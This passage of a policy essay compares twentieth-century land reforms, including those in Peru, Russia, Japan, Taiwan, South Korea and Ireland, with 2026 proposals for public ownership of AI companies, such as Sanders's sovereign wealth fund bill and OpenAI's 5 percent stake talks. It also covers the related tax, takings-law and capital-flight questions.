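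These figures measure how much land states took, not who received it. Cuba took 73 percent of its land, the largest share in the region, but most of it went to state farms. In Davies's theoretical model, an autocrat gives some of the confiscated land to members of the elite to keep them loyal, which can make ownership more unequal than before. Zimbabwe's larger farms, many of which went to officials and officers, fit this model. A few upheavals also raise the average for autocracies. In 1979 alone, the Nicaraguan state took 63 percent of the country's cultivable land.

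The pattern may extend beyond land. *Political regimes and redistribution*, Albertus's doctoral thesis, also uses data on the expropriation of banks and natural resources in Latin America, and again finds the most redistribution under autocracy.

In "A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America," a chapter of *Autocracy and Redistribution*, Albertus (2015) argues that rulers redistribute land when landowners are not among their main supporters and institutions are too weak to stop them. Taking the land then removes a rival and reassures the rulers' own supporters. In a democracy, a legislature can refuse to fund the reform, or a court can strike down the law. In the book's introduction, Albertus (2015) adds that peasant protest seldom causes redistribution directly. More often, once a split among the powerful has made reform possible, protest affects which land the state takes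 and who gets it.

The generals who seized power in Peru in 1968 came mostly from poor provincial families, and landowners had long influenced the army's budget and training. Albertus, in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution Under Autocracy*, used records of about 15,000 expropriated properties, covering 45 percent of the country's farmland, to compare 23 departments, Peru's main regions, from 1969 to 1980. After controlling for income, farm output and urbanisation, he found that a department with land inequality one standard deviation above average had about twice as many expropriations as a department one standard deviation below, a difference of some 600 properties over the whole period. Rural poverty, earlier guerrilla violence and support for APRA, an old political enemy of the army, made no consistent difference.

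Albertus concludes that the generals wanted to destroy a rival elite more than they wanted to help the poorest people or calm rebellious areas. The regression is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because a law that takes land above a ceiling will take more wherever there are more large estates, whatever the motive. The reform's exclusion of most landless labourers and many indigenous communities is better evidence. The army also doubled in size under the generals, and its funding more than quintupled.

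The theory fits most of the ten cases. Rulers in Japan, Taiwan, China and Peru owed landowners little and took a great deal of land, while Diem depended on landlords and took little. It does not fit Ireland, where landlords were well represented in Parliament, yet 44 percent of the island changed hands because the state bought their consent. South Korea's elected Assembly also passed a reform even though a landlords' party held seats in it. The theory therefore explains when states take land cheaply better than it explains when they transfer land at all.

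A split between rulers and landowners does not make a reform last. Military coups interrupted the two largest reforms by democracies in Albertus's data, in Guatemala and Chile. González, cited by Chiang and colleagues, found that Chilean municipalities affected by redistribution in the 1960s voted 3 to 5 percentage points more for the incumbent, but this support could not protect the reform once the army had abolished elections.

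### Reform that provokes unrest

Governments often redistribute land to prevent rebellion, but a disappointing reform can cause one. In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs, peasants bound to a noble's estate, partly because he feared they would otherwise free themselves. In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen studied 3,615 peasant disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871. They compared the change in unrest among serfs with the change among peasants on state and royal land, whom the 1861 reform did not directly affect. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally for both groups, such as a bad harvest.

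In 1861 and 1862, cases of serfs refusing to work, pay or accept the terms rose by 720 percent from their pre-reform level, while cases among other peasants fell slightly. Officials had begun reporting on peasant affairs more often in 1858, which could exaggerate the increase, but it is still about 270 percent when measured against 1858–1860 alone. From 1863, refusals among former serfs were about a fifth below their pre-reform level, although disturbances were larger and more often brought in troops.

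Finkel and colleagues blame the way the nobles shaped the reform. Each landlord could draft the charter that set his former serfs' plots and payments, and the rules gave him many chances to keep good land. Peasants who bought their land had to pay the state for 49 years. At the start of 1863, peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force. Disturbances over the terms were most common where fertile soil made the land more valuable.

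Finkel and Gehlbach argue in *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* (2020) that a weak state often has to let local people who benefit from the old system carry out its reforms. People then judge the result against what the state promised. In the formal model in their 2018 paper, *The Tocqueville Paradox*, reform reduces grievances by improving conditions but adds to them by raising expectations. A tenant who expects to own his field and gets only a lower rent is better off than before but may also be angrier.

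South Vietnam's first reform fits this argument well, since many of the officials who carried it out were landlords. But in Japan, tenants held half the elected seats on the village commissions that carried out the reform, and they stood to gain from it.

Colombia shows that the scale of a reform matters too. *Land Reform as a Counterinsurgency Policy* (Albertus and Kaplan 2013) compared land reform with later guerrilla activity in Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2000. Large landowners had blocked reform in most of the country, and low-level insurgency increased after the small, scattered transfers that did take place. In a few areas where serious violence threatened the elite, the government transferred much more land, and guerrilla activity fell.

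That fall is not conclusive, because places that receive help when violence is at its worst often become calmer anyway. A study of Peru supports the result with a stronger method. Albertus compared neighbouring districts on either side of the line between the core of a land reform zone and its edge, where the state transferred less land. This method, a regression discontinuity, assumes that districts close to the line were otherwise alike. The districts with more reform had less violence during the 1980–2000 conflict between the state and the Shining Path guerrillas.

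In *Land Reform and Rural Conflict*, Albertus also argues that the reform helped Shining Path grow, because the rebels recruited in poor communities it had neglected. Both findings can be true, because a reform can calm the districts it reaches while leaving resentment in those it misses. Over two decades, Brazil gave 70 million hectares to nearly a million families, but it often did so in response to land invasions, so a successful invasion encouraged others nearby.

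Local power also affects whether recipients prosper. Over two centuries, Colombia transferred an area of land the size of the United Kingdom, mostly to landless peasants, yet its land ownership remains among the most unequal in the world. *The Paradox of Land Reform, Inequality and Development in Colombia* finds that land inequality fell and living conditions improved in municipalities without a landed elite. Elsewhere, landed elites counteracted these gains by using local policy to benefit themselves. Taking only part of an elite's land can therefore leave it with enough influence to recover much of what it lost.

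### Secure property and limits on resale

In *Land Power* (2025), Albertus compares four types of reform. Settler reforms gave land to colonists, collective reforms put it under joint farming, cooperative reforms gave it to groups of workers, and land-to-the-tiller reforms gave it to individual families. In a review, Obeng-Odoom (2026) quotes the book's claim that collective and cooperative reforms drove hundreds of millions of people into hunger and poverty, mainly because they failed to secure property rights. He objects that Albertus's account does not always match his own evidence, treats the popularity of land titling as proof that it works, and neglects who gains when land rises in value.

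The ten cases support part of Albertus's claim. All four farmland reforms that clearly lasted gave fields to individual families, while China's collectives and Peru's cooperatives served their members badly. But individual ownership was not enough, because a title protects its holder from neighbours and moneylenders only as long as the government respects it. South Vietnam's 1970 reform gave titles to families, and so did China's until the party took the land back.

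Obeng-Odoom's point about land values also has some support. Taiwan's landlords made gains on exempt fields near towns, and a count of hectares transferred does not capture such gains.

The best test of resale limits comes from Japan, where households mostly kept the farmland they needed permission to sell but not the company shares they could sell freely. The test is imperfect because the two assets differ in other ways. South Korea's experience also suggests that limits on selling land did not need strict enforcement. Many recipients there broke the ban on selling, but they often sold to other farm households, so most land stayed with the people who worked it.

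### The East Asian cases are not independent

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are usually cited as evidence that land reform can succeed with low compensation, but they shared many conditions, so they are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be. South Vietnam in 1970 had some of those conditions, and Ireland had none.

| Condition | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | South Vietnam, 1970 | Ireland |
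|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese-era land records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Land left by expelled Japanese owners | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| American aid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High inflation before or during payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Communist rival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unelected or occupying rulers | Yes | At first | Yes | Partly | No |
| Farmers kept ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

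The reforms also influenced one another. Wolf Ladejinsky advised on land reform in both Japan and Taiwan, and Taiwanese officials visited Japan before finishing their own law. Chiang and colleagues note that South Korea's three-hectare limit followed Japan's design. American policy also linked the reforms, and the first head of President Truman's Point Four aid programme promised a "capitalistic type of land reform" in the countries it aided.

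A standard formula for correlated observations shows how much this matters. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they contain as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases. Nobody can measure ρ for three land reforms, but if it were 0.7, the three East Asian successes would count as:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 cases

These three cases alone therefore cannot show which of the shared conditions mattered, but evidence from other countries rules out a few simple answers. South Vietnam had American aid, a Communist rival and, for its first reform, Ladejinsky's advice, so those were not enough to make a reform last. North Korea had the same Japanese land records as the South, and its Japanese owners had also left, but its government collectivised the farms in the 1950s, so good records and the owners' departure were not enough either.

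Ireland is the most useful comparison because its reform lasted without any of the conditions in the table. In both Ireland and East Asia, officials could rely on existing records of land or rents, most buyers were already farming the fields they bought, and the state eventually paid the owners nearly all it had promised them. No later government in the four countries wanted to take the land back. South Vietnam's 1970 reform also gave fields to the families farming them, but it did not last because the state that had issued the titles lost the war.

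## Current proposals for sharing AI wealth

The farmland reforms that clearly lasted gave families their own fields. Most current proposals for sharing AI wealth would give people less, either a cash payment or a claim on a state-owned fund. In the United States, the plans that politicians and AI companies discussed in 2026 ranged from a voluntary 5 percent public stake in the leading AI companies to a compulsory 50 percent stake.

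### From payments to ownership

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) order the main proposals by how much control each would give people over the capital that produces most income once machines can do all work.

| Proposal | Who owns the capital | What people receive | People's control over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Cash, paid for by taxes | Through elections |
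| Public wealth fund | The state | Dividends or public services | Through elections and the state's votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Each person | Dividends on their own shares | Through their own votes as shareholders |

One advantage of owning shares over taxing profits is that a shareholder keeps its votes and dividends if a company moves abroad, whereas a government may lose the power to tax it. Citizens might have more influence through a democratically run fund with one large block of shares than through shares of their own, because millions of small shareholders seldom vote together.

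Trammell and Ho also describe a more extreme scheme, in which each citizen owns some machines and can shut them down with a kill switch. They admit that this could be very dangerous, but use it to explain why control might matter. Workers can strike, which may be one reason democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution. People living on a basic income have nothing to withhold if the state cuts their payments. However, rich countries already support many people who earn little from their labour, above all the elderly. This is only partly reassuring, because most of today's taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, while the owners of an automated economy would not expect to need a basic income.

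People who want the security of owning capital could buy shares with their basic income, but the state might do better to hand out shares directly. This is because some people would save too little, concentrated ownership threatens everyone's political freedom, and large investors can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers.

Growiec and colleagues argue that basic capital works only if people can neither sell their holdings nor accumulate other people's. The People's Policy Project's 2018 plan, *Social Wealth Fund for America*, meets this condition. It would give every American one share in a public fund, which they could not sell but which would pay a yearly dividend. The plan falls between a public wealth fund and basic capital because individuals would nominally own the fund while its managers controlled the companies.

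Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a basic income funded by taxes on AI firms, according to Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026). Growiec and colleagues describe another way to fund one, in which governments would cap the total production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Because companies would pay before they built anything, they would find it harder to hide their profits from the tax office.

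### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most far-reaching of these plans, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would tax each large AI company by making it issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50 percent of the company. It covers businesses that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part.

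A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. Half the votes are enough to block any decision that needs a majority, but not to pass one. The directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even where these goals conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other shareholders.

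Existing owners would keep half of each company but would in effect receive no compensation for the other half, just as China's landlords received none.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The calculation takes 5 percent of $7 trillion, which is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from company dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company and private shareholders would receive the same dividends on the other half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

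Technology companies usually reinvest their profits rather than pay them out as dividends. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a critique of the plan, the policy blogger Cameron (2026) writes that the promised 5 percent is about ten times the usual dividend on technology shares. At a tenth of the promised rate, the payment would be about $100 a person. The companies could pay more by investing less, but then they would grow more slowly.

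Sanders's office also states that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and people who relied on its payments would feel the loss. Such payments can vary widely: Alaska's oil-funded Permanent Fund, the bill's own example, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 a year later.

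BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and its referral to the Senate Finance Committee as the last action. When Sanders introduced it, Mollenkamp wrote in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

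### The arithmetic of new shares

A company can give the public a stake without anyone handing over existing shares. If it has 100 shares and issues 100 more to a public fund, the fund owns half. In general, a stake of s requires this many new shares for each existing one:

s / (1 − s)

Creating a 50 percent stake requires issuing as many new shares as already exist (a ratio of 1), while a 5 percent stake requires about five new shares for every hundred existing ones (a ratio of 0.053).

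The public can also build up a large stake gradually. Suppose a company issues new shares to the fund every year, equal to 2 percent of the enlarged company. Each issue dilutes all earlier shares, including the fund's own, so after t years the fund owns:

1 − 0.98ᵗ

After 20 years this comes to 33 percent. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once made a similar proposal for a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of large companies' market value, payable in shares. Gardels suggests in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that such a tax could give every citizen an investment account.

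| Years of share issues | Public stake at 2% a year | Public stake at 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 22% |
| 20 | 33% | 40% |
| 30 | 45% | 53% |

A gradual scheme takes less from owners in any one year. If the company's value grows by 8 percent a year, an owner who gives up 2 percent of her holding each year still sees it grow by 5.8 percent. But many successive governments must be willing to continue the scheme, and owners can lobby against it every year.

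Sanders's bill would give the Treasury a large initial transfer and then half of all later share issues. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it public, raises another $20 billion from investors. The company is now worth $220 billion, so the public's half rises from $100 billion to $110 billion. New investors will pay only what their shares are worth, so the extra $10 billion comes from the earlier private owners. For them, raising money by selling shares would carry a 50 percent tax. The bill does not tax borrowing this way, so AI companies would have a strong reason to take on debt.

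### OpenAI and the White House

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper does not specify the size of the public stake, and governments and AI companies would work out together how to finance the fund. It describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

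Altman met Sanders that month and told him he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, but could not support a 50 percent stake (Fortune, 2026). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values that stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman reportedly wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's.

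A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $125 per American. At a 5 percent annual payout, each person would receive about $6 a year. Even if several other companies joined, the fund would do little to replace lost wages unless the companies' value rose many times over.

The status of the offer is unclear. A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026), and Altman told Fortune (2026) that the reports contained many inaccuracies. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately denied the plan.

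President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes. When Time magazine asked him in an October interview whether he would take stakes in AI companies, he replied, "I might." Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stakes as voluntary deals with individual companies. In June the White House had not explained how much it wanted to own or what it would do with the shares. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported a public wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. In Trammell and Ho's ordering, Bessent's idea is closer to basic capital, although it would leave out most adults.

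### Taxes for different stages of automation

A basic income needs tax revenue, and automation would shrink the main source of it. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out which taxes a government should rely on as machines replace workers.

| Stage | Tax on labour income | Tax on consumption | Tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's economy | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
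| AI displaces labour, humans still consume most output | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| AI systems also absorb most resources | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

They argue for taxing consumption in the middle stage because, unlike a tax on investment returns, it doesn't discourage saving. If an investment earns 5 percent a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. A 40 percent tax on the yearly return cuts the rate to 3 percent and the final sum to $243, so people have less reason to save. A constant tax on spending raises prices by the same proportion now and in 30 years, so people who save don't lose more to the tax than people who spend now. The rich still pay it when they spend their existing wealth.

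By the same reasoning, taxes on AI use should at this stage fall only on the final customer, as a sales tax does. A tax on chips or robots would discourage companies from building them. Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for economic rents, which are profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. A government can tax these rents heavily without reducing investment, though in practice they are hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks.

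In the last stage, AI systems would use much of their output to expand further, and people would consume too little of it for a consumption tax to raise enough. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the growing stock of AI capital to harvesting, because taking too much leaves less to grow, while taking too little makes people wait needlessly for the benefits. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent.

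Public funds and basic capital should come first, as preparation. They give people a share of the gains if AI turns out to be very profitable, without a high tax on new investment. Sanders's bill only partly fits this reasoning. A one-off levy on existing shares need not reduce investment, but his levy on later share issues would tax new investment directly.

A consumption tax also does little to change who owns the machines. A billionaire who saves nearly everything pays little of the tax, while her fortune and influence keep growing. This matters a great deal if the aim is to spread control, but less if it is to raise money at the lowest economic cost.

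### How basic income and basic capital affect inequality

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies by measuring inequality in both income and ownership. In an economy of ten people, for example, one person might own all the machines, which do all the work and earn $1,000 a year. The state could take half of this income in tax and share it equally among the ten, or it could divide half of the machines equally among them.

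| | Income of the original owner | Income of each other person | Original owner's share of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | $1,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 50% tax and basic income | $550 | $50 | 100% |
| Half the machines as basic capital | $550 | $50 | 55% |

Incomes are the same under both policies at first, but only basic capital changes who owns the machines. If the machines' income doubles, everyone with basic capital automatically receives $100. A basic income rises only if the law ties it to capital income, and the machines' owner has a reason to lobby for a slower increase, hide income or move it abroad.

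A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, does worst in the long run. Growiec and colleagues expect software to become abundant, because a company can copy a model onto as many chips as it has. Chips and robots would then be the scarce inputs, and nearly all income would go to their owners. This result depends on AI companies competing with each other. If a few firms kept control of the best models, they could charge high prices for a long time, and a tax on those prices would keep raising money.

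The model gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and it does not specify how people would change their saving under each policy. It supports basic capital most strongly if machines can do every essential task, since wages otherwise remain a large part of income.

### The case against state ownership

A government that owns AI companies profits from businesses it also regulates. News of OpenAI's possible offer came days after Washington delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. If such a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent public stake would lose about $4 billion, and a 50 percent stake about $43 billion. The government already has a smaller interest of this kind because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. A large shareholding would add to that interest and make the loss visible the day the share price fell.

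The Trump administration's existing stakes in other industries give critics more evidence. When the government became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, it gave up its rights to reclaim money or share profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant, according to Fortune (2026). Accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's stake had sharply raised the share price. The White House says his children manage the assets in a trust, and nobody has alleged insider trading. The government has filed no public securities disclosures for its stakes in private companies, so citizens cannot easily check what they own.

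Sanders's bill has stricter rules. Commissioners could hold no shares in the AI companies, could not join one within five years of leaving, and would have to publish their votes every quarter. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House would draw up all the lists from which the president chooses commissioners. A party that controlled the White House and both chambers could therefore pick all seven, although no more than four could be its own members.

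The think tank American Action Forum objects that the bill would override the boards and shareholders who normally approve new shares. Owners could also challenge the transfer in court or try to move their companies abroad.

A fund can vote its shares and collect dividends at the same time, so Cameron goes too far when he argues that it cannot both regulate companies and pay for public benefits. He assumes the fund must sell its shares to raise cash, and so lose its votes. His argument about value is stronger. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and investors would pay less for companies whose largest shareholder had that aim, so the fund might be worth much less than $7 trillion. Slower development could still be worthwhile if it prevented serious harm, but the public could not count on the full dividend as well.

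Critics also warn against tying public money to a few companies. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Ethan Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want the state as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but a later Congress could repeal that rule or pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget.

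The risk is less serious for the public than for an ordinary investor. If AI disappoints, the fund loses value, but most people still have their jobs. If AI replaces their work, the shares should be worth most when wages are lowest. That protection fails if the fund owns the wrong companies, for instance because a new competitor overtakes today's leaders or the gains go to firms that use AI rather than build it. A fund spread across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would cover more of these outcomes but give the public less influence over the companies building AI.

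## What carries over from land to AI capital

A land reform usually gave a field to a family that was already farming it. AI capital consists mostly of companies. Their machines age quickly, their engineers can resign, and they can move their legal home abroad. Some of these differences make redistribution harder than it was with land, and others make it easier.

### How the two assets differ

| | Farmland | AI capital | Effect on redistribution |
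|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Fixed | Companies, profits and new equipment can move | Harder |
| Lifespan | Permanent with ordinary care | A few years for chips | Harder to hand out, but new equipment soon outweighs old |
| Operation | Tenants already work it | Needs specialist staff and constant reinvestment | Harder |
| Supply | Nearly fixed | Grows with investment | Harder to tax, but competition can reduce owners' income |
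| Division | Small plots may not support a family | Shares divide without losing value | Easier |
| Records | Need surveys and local knowledge | Companies keep share registers | Easier for shares, harder for machines |

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) assumes that AI computing equipment loses 18 percent of its value each year, compared with 5 percent for robots. The 18 percent is an average across chips, which become obsolete in two or three years, and buildings, which last 15 to 30. A household that received $10,000 of this equipment and replaced none of it would have about $1,400 left after ten years, whereas paddy land bought in 1948 did not need replacing by 1958. Giving people shares in companies that replace their own machines therefore makes more sense than giving them the equipment. But shareholders depend on managers, who can dilute their stakes by issuing new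 shares, as happened in Japan.

Because AI equipment depreciates quickly, a state could also claim a stake only in new equipment and soon have a stake in most of the stock, without taking any existing machine from its owner. At a depreciation rate of 18 percent a year, today's equipment loses half its value in three and a half years and 86 percent in ten. Land reformers lacked this option because nobody could create much new farmland, so they had to take existing fields.

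Redistributing AI capital might lead owners to build less of it. A tax on unimproved land doesn't have this problem, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest that an AI economy will have a few assets that are similarly fixed in supply, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and datasets that nobody can recreate. But some assets only look fixed. A heavy tax on known rare-earth deposits, for example, would discourage companies from searching for new ones.

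An AI company's value also depends on people who can leave. Former tenants could bring in the next harvest without their landlord, but the five Korean landlords who took over a textile mill gave it up within a year. The Sanders bill's claim to half of all later share issues includes shares issued as pay, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). To give its engineers $1 billion in shares, a company would have to issue $2 billion. A foreign rival, or a start-up too small for the tax, could offer them a stake without issuing the extra shares.

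### A tax or a taking

American owners could receive full compensation for a compulsory share transfer or none, depending on whether the courts treated it as a taking or a tax. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", which courts normally measure by market value, when it takes private property for public use, but the government owes no compensation for a tax.

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill calls the transfer an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the new shares must match the company's existing mix of shares.

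In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin considers the plan an obvious taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking where New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box, so Somin argues that taking half a company must count too. He thinks calling it a tax changes nothing, because otherwise the government could take over a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights. He also stresses that control is a central part of ownership, and that Sanders openly wants the government to have control.

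In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz defend a tax paid in new shares, which they proposed before Sanders did. They argue that issuing these shares confiscates nothing, because existing shareholders keep all their shares, which only lose value. Their later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

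The main legal hurdle may be fungibility, meaning whether an asset's units are interchangeable. On one reading of the case law, a government demand for money or other fungible assets is a tax, while a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset is a taking. Investors often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but no court has decided whether shares count as fungible for this purpose.

The oyster-shell case is less reassuring after Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015). The Supreme Court ruled there that the government had taken property when it made raisin growers set aside part of their crop, 47 percent in one year. Raisins are about as fungible as shells. The government did not present the raisin programme as a tax, so the ruling does not settle the question, but it shows that fungibility alone may not keep a transfer from counting as a taking.

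Other tests of whether the bill is a tax or a taking give mixed results. It would affect only a limited number of companies, though it defines them by size and activity. It resembles a taking because it requires a particular kind of property, but it is meant to benefit the whole population, as a tax would. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their own version would probably look like a property tax in its economic effect. That creates a separate problem, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes on property among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies in a few states.

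A 50 percent stake that gives the state a veto is therefore hard to defend as an ordinary tax, while a stake of a few percent would have a better chance. A tax set in dollars that companies may pay in shares would be safer still. *Sharing the Algorithm* notes that the law has long accepted payment in kind, but that setting the amount itself in shares is untested. Japan's capital levy of 1946 was set in yen, and taxpayers short of cash could hand over property. However, a tax set in dollars would require officials to value every private AI company, while claiming a fixed fraction of its shares would not.

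Under American law, the effective compensation rate is thus likely to be either 0 or close to 1. Most of the land reforms fell between these extremes, and Japan's Supreme Court expressly allowed a "reasonable" price below market value. Voluntary deals like those of the Trump administration avoid the choice, and Somin finds them less obviously unconstitutional. Under such deals, companies might be compensated with lighter regulation, and nobody could calculate what that was worth. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that this administration or the next could cancel such a deal without consulting the public.

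### Full price over twenty years

Suppose the state buys half of a $1 trillion company at its full price of $500 billion, and pays $25 billion at the end of each year for 20 years without interest. At a market interest rate of i, the payments are worth:

25 × (1 − (1 + i)⁻²⁰) / i

Suppose a government took $500 billion of AI capital and paid the owners $25 billion a year for 20 years, without interest. At a 5 percent discount rate, those payments are worth $312 billion today, or 62 percent of the capital's value. At 10 percent, they are worth $213 billion, or 43 percent. Most East Asian landlords received a smaller share than either, but an American court that found a taking would probably reject both, because owners are entitled to interest when payment is late. Full compensation over the same 20 years would require about $40 billion a year at 5 percent interest and $59 billion at 10 percent.

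Taiwan's farmers paid for their fields from the harvest. Dividends on the public half of this company would cover even the interest-free payments only if they reached 5 percent, about ten times the usual rate for technology shares. On the same terms, compensation for the shares in Sen. Bernie Sanders's fund would, for 20 years, absorb the whole payout his office suggests.

The valuation date matters as much as the interest rate. Sanders's $7 trillion estimate used share prices from June 2026, and AI shares fell sharply that autumn. The table shows what happens if the law fixes the price at $500 billion and the market moves before the transfer.

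| Market value of the half on the day of transfer | Effective rate at 5% | Effective rate at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $375 billion | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| $500 billion | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| $625 billion | 0.50 | 0.34 |

American courts generally base compensation on market value on the day of the taking and ignore changes that the government's own plan caused. With shares, those changes could be large. If investors see a one-in-five chance that the state will take half of a company without payment, its shares should fall by about 10 percent in advance. Land prices in South Korea fell for the same reason in the late 1940s.

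This effect would be hard to separate from an ordinary slump, because AI shares can also fall for other reasons, such as doubts about the return on AI spending. An average price from the year before a bill's announcement would be harder to distort. The state could also link its payments to the company's later value, much as Taiwan linked its bonds to crop prices. This would make the starting date less important, but former owners would keep much of the growth that the reform aims to share.

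### Capital flight

Landlords could hide land or sell it early, but they could not take it abroad. Rich owners of AI companies can emigrate, and the companies can change their legal home, build new data centres elsewhere, and record profits in a low-tax country. The Center Square reports analysts' warnings that Sanders's bill would send AI companies offshore.

The best evidence on emigration comes from small yearly wealth taxes. Wossnig relies on research that found about 2 percent fewer top wealth-holders for each percentage point of tax. In his simulation, a 5 percent wealth tax ends with 7.6 percent of household wealth abroad, which weakens the tax without making it ineffective. These results are little help in predicting the response to a 50 percent levy, where the same rule would imply that every rich owner leaves.

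A surprise one-off transfer of shares is harder to escape than a yearly tax, because the state keeps the shares even if the company later moves. Korinek and Lockwood find that, in theory, an unexpected levy on existing wealth also does less harm than a continuing tax on investment returns, since people cannot undo their past saving. But they reject the levy as impractical, because owners would call it expropriation and a government that had taken wealth once could not credibly promise never to do so again.

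They show that a constant consumption tax can do much the same thing more quietly. A tax of τ on all spending has the same effect as a one-off levy on existing wealth, plus a continuing tax on wages, both at a rate of:

τ / (1 + τ)

A 25 percent consumption tax matches a 20 percent levy, and a 100 percent consumption tax would match a 50 percent levy. No company would have to issue shares, so the legal problem of a taking would largely disappear. But the tax would also fall on workers for as long as they earned wages, and it would give the public no votes in the companies.

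A surprise levy is unlikely in a democracy because a bill takes months to pass. Korean landlords used a similar delay to sell their land. Japan prevented this by basing its purchases on who had owned each field at an earlier date. Sanders's bill takes a comparable precaution. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* describes the bill's rule for deciding when a foreign company counts as "inverted", which roughly means an American company that has moved its legal home abroad but kept much the same owners.

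Such rules can keep existing companies in the United States, where they have staff, data centres and customers, but cannot make founders start the next AI company there. This matters more for AI than for most industries because today's models and chips lose their value quickly.

### Countries that own AI and countries that import it

Wossnig's main finding is that a country whose residents own the AI companies needs nearly the opposite policies from one that rents its AI from abroad. His simulated economy has 2,000 households and uses robots for routine work and AI for cognitive work. The AI's owner charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value that cognitive work produces. In the mature economy, the fee is about 13 percent of national output.

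In the United States, this income goes to American shareholders. It makes the country more unequal, but the government can reach it by taxing its residents. In the simulation, a 5 percent wealth tax lowers inequality to about the level of a country whose AI owners live abroad.

Wossnig uses the United Kingdom as an example of a country that imports AI and pays foreign owners a fee to use it. British businesses deduct the fee before they calculate their taxable profit, so it isn't subject to British corporate tax, and Britain cannot collect a wealth tax from an owner in San Francisco. The foreign owners then use the money to buy British companies.

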